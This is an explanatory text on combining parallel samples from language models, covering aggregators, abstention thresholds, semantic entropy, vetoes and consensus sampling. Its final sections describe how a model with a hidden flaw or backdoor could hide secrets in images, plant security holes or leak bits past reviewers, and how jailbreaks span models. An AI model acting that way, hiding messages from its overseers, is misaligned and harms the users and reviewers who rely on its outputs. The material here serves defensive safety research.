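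Aggregators seem to rarely give a correct answer that none of the samples contain. Qi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter aggregator on sets of five samples and sorted its outputs by where the answer came from. On MATH, it copied a correct answer from a sample on 75.6% of the problems and gave a correct answer that no sample appeared to contain on 3.6%. When they read the second group, they found that in most cases a sample did contain the answer, in a format the parser had missed. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, the aggregator was wrong on about 52% of the problems because no sample was right. It copied a wrong answer in roughly half of these cases and made up a new one in the rest. The aggregator also did worse when given 20 samples.

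Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a similar ceiling in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They say that many of the strongest recent reasoning systems rely on generating solutions in parallel and then aggregating them. On four mathematics benchmarks, this method beat both single answers and majority voting for Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large open-weight model, and for two small Qwen3 models. When they repeated the aggregation, feeding each round's answers into the next, the small models' accuracy never passed the initial pass@4. They conclude that a model can't build correct solutions from incorrect ones.

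Their later results suggest that this limit isn't strict. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only to aggregate started with a pass@4 of 27.4%, averaged over four benchmarks, and reached 31.5% after three rounds. In later rounds, it may have drawn indirectly on more than four of the original samples. Without further training, the same base model got worse with every round, from 15.5% for its first answers to 14.3%, 13.4% and 11.5%.

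The most direct test is *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). Its method, TTT-Consolidate, briefly trains a small add-on to the model's weights to predict the text of the samples. The adjusted model then answers the question without the samples in its prompt. An earlier round of training, on solutions written by stronger models, prepares the add-on to learn usefully from samples.

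The table gives averages over ten mathematics and science benchmarks with Qwen3-4B. The tests used sets of eight samples chosen to be poor, so the averages aren't ordinary benchmark scores.

| Method | All eight samples wrong | At most three right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 22.7% |
| Model reasons with the samples in its prompt | 19.6% | 35.0% |
| TTT-Consolidate | 40.8% | 57.6% |

The same model scored 46.7% on these benchmarks when it reasoned from scratch with up to 16,000 tokens and no samples. So when every sample is wrong, ignoring the samples works better than any of the three aggregators. Voting does the most harm, followed by having the model read the samples in its prompt. Wu and colleagues take the recovered answers as a sign that failed attempts contain useful partial reasoning. The model might have found some of those answers without the samples, but TTT-Consolidate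 did better when it had more wrong samples to learn from, which wouldn't happen if the model ignored them.

Attempts at long tasks by *agents*, models that search or use tools over many steps, can be too long to read in full. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an aggregator that looks up parts of the attempts as it needs them. In 19 cases from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the aggregator failed even though at least one of eight attempts was right. It missed the decisive passage in about 10% of these cases, and in 68% it found the right information but misread or ignored it.

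Synthesis can still beat voting on agent work. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports that its method, which combines the work of parallel agents through the model's internal representations, beat majority voting on eight of nine datasets. In some cases the model made an extra tool call to check a claim before answering and found evidence that none of the agents had collected.

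## How can an aggregator decide when not to answer?

The aggregators described so far return something even when every sample gives a different answer. An aggregator can instead *abstain*, which means it returns "no answer". The simplest version takes a majority vote and abstains unless agreement, the share of samples that give the winning answer, reaches a threshold. This works only if the samples can differ. With a single sample, or at a temperature near 0, agreement is always 100% and the aggregator never abstains.

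*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of declining to answer to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a "reject option", which weighed the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for refusing to decide.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the aggregator answers. Accuracy then counts only the answered questions. Suppose a model draws ten samples on each of ten questions, with these invented results:

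| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Winning answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With a threshold of 60%, the aggregator answers questions 1 to 8 and gets six right, so its coverage is 80% and its accuracy is 75%. With a threshold of 80%, it answers questions 1 to 6 and gets five right, so coverage falls to 60% and accuracy rises to 83%. The stricter threshold avoids the mistake on question 7 but gives up the correct answer to question 8.

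The best threshold depends on how harmful a mistake is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.75.

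| Agreement needed | Coverage | Accuracy | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 60% | −6 |
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 83% | 2 |
| 100% | 30% | 67% | −1 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) derives that the total score is positive only when accuracy on the answered questions exceeds t. Requiring all ten samples to agree does worse here than requiring 80% agreement, because all ten give the same wrong answer to question 3. Any agreement threshold strict enough to remove that mistake would also remove questions 1 and 2.

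On real tasks, abstaining can raise accuracy far more than voting does. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of an AI agent gained 0 to 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, to 87–88%, at a coverage of 54–62%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured the same trade for a panel of four models from different families:

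| Benchmark | Accuracy when always answering | Coverage when all four agree | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

Abstaining doesn't correct wrong answers. On OlympiadBench, the panel answered about 49% of all questions correctly when it required unanimity, compared with 73% when it always answered. The perfect score on AIME 2024 covers only ten problems. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time, and requiring more agreement couldn't help because the panel already agreed completely.

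### Does agreement mean that an answer is right?

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" (2022) found that agreement among sampled answers correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. That evidence came from arithmetic problems, whose answers a program can match exactly.

*Semantic entropy* extends the idea to answers in free text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. If pⱼ is the share of answers in group j, the entropy is

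−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

In the email example, the meeting has moved to Friday in three samples and is cancelled in two, so the entropy is 0.67. It would be 0 if all five samples had the same meaning and 1.61 if all five differed. A program can abstain when the entropy is high. But the grouping can be wrong. In one example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly marked the model as uncertain.

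Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on the probabilities of the exact wording.

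The method is meant to catch wrong answers that vary from run to run, and its designers warn that it doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more samples at T = 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of all errors.

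On repeated errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low AUROC follows almost directly from the definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of 0 and no correct answer can score lower. Testing signals that don't rely on agreement is more informative. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors, for questions of the kind it was trained on. Adding a second classifier, which used another model's internal states as it processed the same answer, raised the range to 0.81–0.93 and helped in all eight comparisons.

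Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement on harder questions, using the GPT-4.1 data that Zhang and colleagues later analysed. The 53 course members drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in total. Agreement and the correctness of the vote had a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always rise together. Ding's figures for GPQA-Diamond show what a threshold of 80% agreement would achieve:

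| Model | Vote accuracy when always answering | Coverage at 80% agreement | Accuracy at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1, the largest model, abstaining on 23% of the questions raised accuracy by only 4 points. It had the highest average agreement of the three models, 89%, but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini. The figures don't cover models trained to reason at length, but those models could have the same problem, since Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

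Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most frequent answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35% of the questions. Both accuracy figures are uncertain with so few questions. Using a different order for each sample might help, because a preference for a position would then make the samples disagree.

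Requiring agreement between models from different companies might also help, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Ding looked only at GPQA questions that both models got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 such questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14, both about twice the rate expected by chance. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model answered correctly, and questions with four options leave fewer ways to be wrong. A second model therefore catches many repeated errors, mostly by answering correctly, but when it is also wrong, it may well give the same wrong answer.

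### Challenging a unanimous answer

A program can also check more than the vote count when all the samples agree, because unanimous answers can be wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers and searches medical texts if they disagree. With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a benchmark of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

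Their method challenges each unanimous answer. The model writes search queries for evidence against its own answer, the system retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in the prompt. Wrong unanimous answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time, and correct ones 3.3–5.5%. The challenge therefore helps identify wrong answers, but it leaves at least 73% of them unchanged. The method combines it with a measure of whether the conclusions of the eight chains of reasoning support one another.

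The method sets the threshold using questions with known answers and an exact binomial test. Suppose the user will accept an error rate of at most 15%, and at a candidate threshold the aggregator answers 100 questions and gets 8 wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, 8 or fewer mistakes would occur only 2.7% of the time, so the threshold passes a test at the 5% level. With 9 mistakes, the probability is 5.5% and the threshold fails. A program that tries several thresholds has to make each test stricter to correct for the number of tests.

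With a 15% target, the rule answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The target was easy to meet on MedQA, where the unanimous answers had an error rate of 13.4% before any abstention. The guarantee requires that future questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so a threshold set on exam questions could fail badly on the expert-level ones.

### Vetoes

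An aggregator can also abstain to avoid returning harmful text. Suppose each of five independent samples is harmful with probability 0.1, and a checker recognises harmful text without error. A rule that withholds the output if any sample is harmful will abstain with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41% of the time, whereas a single random sample is harmful 10% of the time.

| Rule | No output | Harmful output |
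|---|---|---|
| Return a random sample | never | 10% |
| Abstain if all five are harmful, otherwise return a random one | 0.001% | just under 10% |
| Abstain if at least three are harmful, otherwise return a random one | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Abstain if any is harmful | 41% | never |

With a perfect checker, a veto blocks answers unnecessarily, because the program could discard the harmful samples and return one of the others. It would then have nothing to return in only one of every 100,000 requests. A veto makes more sense if one harmful sample suggests that the request itself is dangerous, or if the samples are separate reviews of one draft. Suppose each of five independent reviews flags a safe draft with probability 0.1 and a harmful draft with probability 0.7.

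| Flags needed to withhold the draft | Safe drafts withheld | Harmful drafts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared two rules for combining the verdicts of three AI judges. Accepting a proof only if all three passed it, rather than if a majority did, raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct by 11.1 percentage points but lowered the share of correct proofs that were accepted by 13.5 points.

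### Consensus sampling

A model with a hidden flaw could encode a secret in an ordinary-looking image, or plant a security hole in a long program, in ways that reviewers provably can't detect by inspecting the output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this by comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the same output. A model that hid a secret in an image gives that image a much higher probability than other models do.

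The user supplies k models, the number s of them to treat as safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
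4. If step 3 rejects the output, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. Models 1 and 2 rarely write the harmful text, while model 3 always does.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Safe text B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Harmful text | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 |

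Picking a model at random and returning its output would give the harmful text 34% of the time. Consensus sampling also draws it 34% of the time in each round, but accepts it with probability 0.01/0.34, or about 3%.

The guarantee has a short proof. In each round, the probability of drawing an output is the average of its k probabilities. The acceptance ratio has that same average as its denominator, so the two cancel. The probability of returning the output in one round is therefore the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Adding over all harmful outputs and all R rounds gives

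P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average probability of harm for the s safest models)

This holds for any definition of harm, even an unwritten one. If Z is the chance that a single round accepts something, the algorithm abstains in all R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.405.

| Rounds R | Abstains | Harmful output | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 2.3% | 5% |
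| 20 | 0.003% | 2.5% | 20% |

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. The method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and the third gave all its probability to its own image.

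Separately trained models may overlap far less, especially on long texts. If one model writes a 100-token text and the other two give each token 10% less probability on average, they give the whole text only 0.9¹⁰⁰ times the first model's probability. The chance of acceptance is then about 0.008%, so the algorithm would abstain almost every time, even though nothing is wrong with the text. Kalai and colleagues call this a central limitation and expect more overlap in short or tightly specified outputs. They prove a limit on how often the algorithm abstains only when most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap.

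The method also needs the probability of a given text under every model, which services that return only text don't supply. Its guarantee applies to each request separately. With R rounds, a flawed model could leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds, and these leaks can add up over many requests.

### Answering instead of abstaining

When the models' distributions don't overlap, asking for help can be more useful than abstaining. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a learner that copies a demonstrator. The learner gives each action the lowest probability that any of its likely models of the demonstrator assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

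*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) removes abstention. Its variant, *reliable consensus sampling*, keeps the rejected outputs and their acceptance probabilities. After R rejections, it shortlists up to s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up the largest k − s of the k model probabilities, then returns the output with the highest total.

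This adds a term to the guarantee, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback output is harmful. The term can be large. With R = 1, the fallback has only one rejected output to choose from, so the method always returns the first draw. In the example, it returns harmful text 34% of the time, compared with 1% for consensus sampling. The last step also favours outputs to which a few models give a very high probability, and a malicious model can inflate the probabilities it gives. Model 3's harmful text would be chosen whenever it reached the shortlist.

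In simulations averaged over three settings, reliable consensus sampling returned an output from a safe model 77.4% of the time, while consensus sampling did so 12.6% of the time and abstained 75.8% of the time. This leaves about 23% of cases in which reliable consensus sampling returned an unsafe model's output, compared with about 12% for consensus sampling. Reliable consensus sampling is therefore better for someone who needs an answer every time, and worse for someone who would rather get no answer than a harmful one. The researchers simulated unsafe models by distorting the probabilities of safe ones, and classed outputs by which model produced them, not by their content.

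### Why samples from one model aren't enough

Running consensus sampling on k copies of one model is equivalent to sampling from that model once. All copies assign the same probability to any given output, so the two averages in step 3 are equal and the algorithm always accepts the first draw. The guarantee still holds, but it limits risk only relative to the model's own, which is unchanged.

A vote over samples from one model tends towards the model's most likely output, so it can remove only harmful outputs that the model produces occasionally. Five samples from model 3 in the example would all contain the same harmful text. A *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular prompt triggers, could cause the same agreement in a model that behaves well on every other prompt.

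Kalai and colleagues suggest varying a model's system instructions as one way to get distributions that differ but still overlap. The variants would share weights, though, so a backdoor in the weights could affect all of them. With separately developed models, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of them. Separate development protects less against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models. If a jailbreak leaves fewer than s models safe, the guaranteed limit is R times a risk that is already high.
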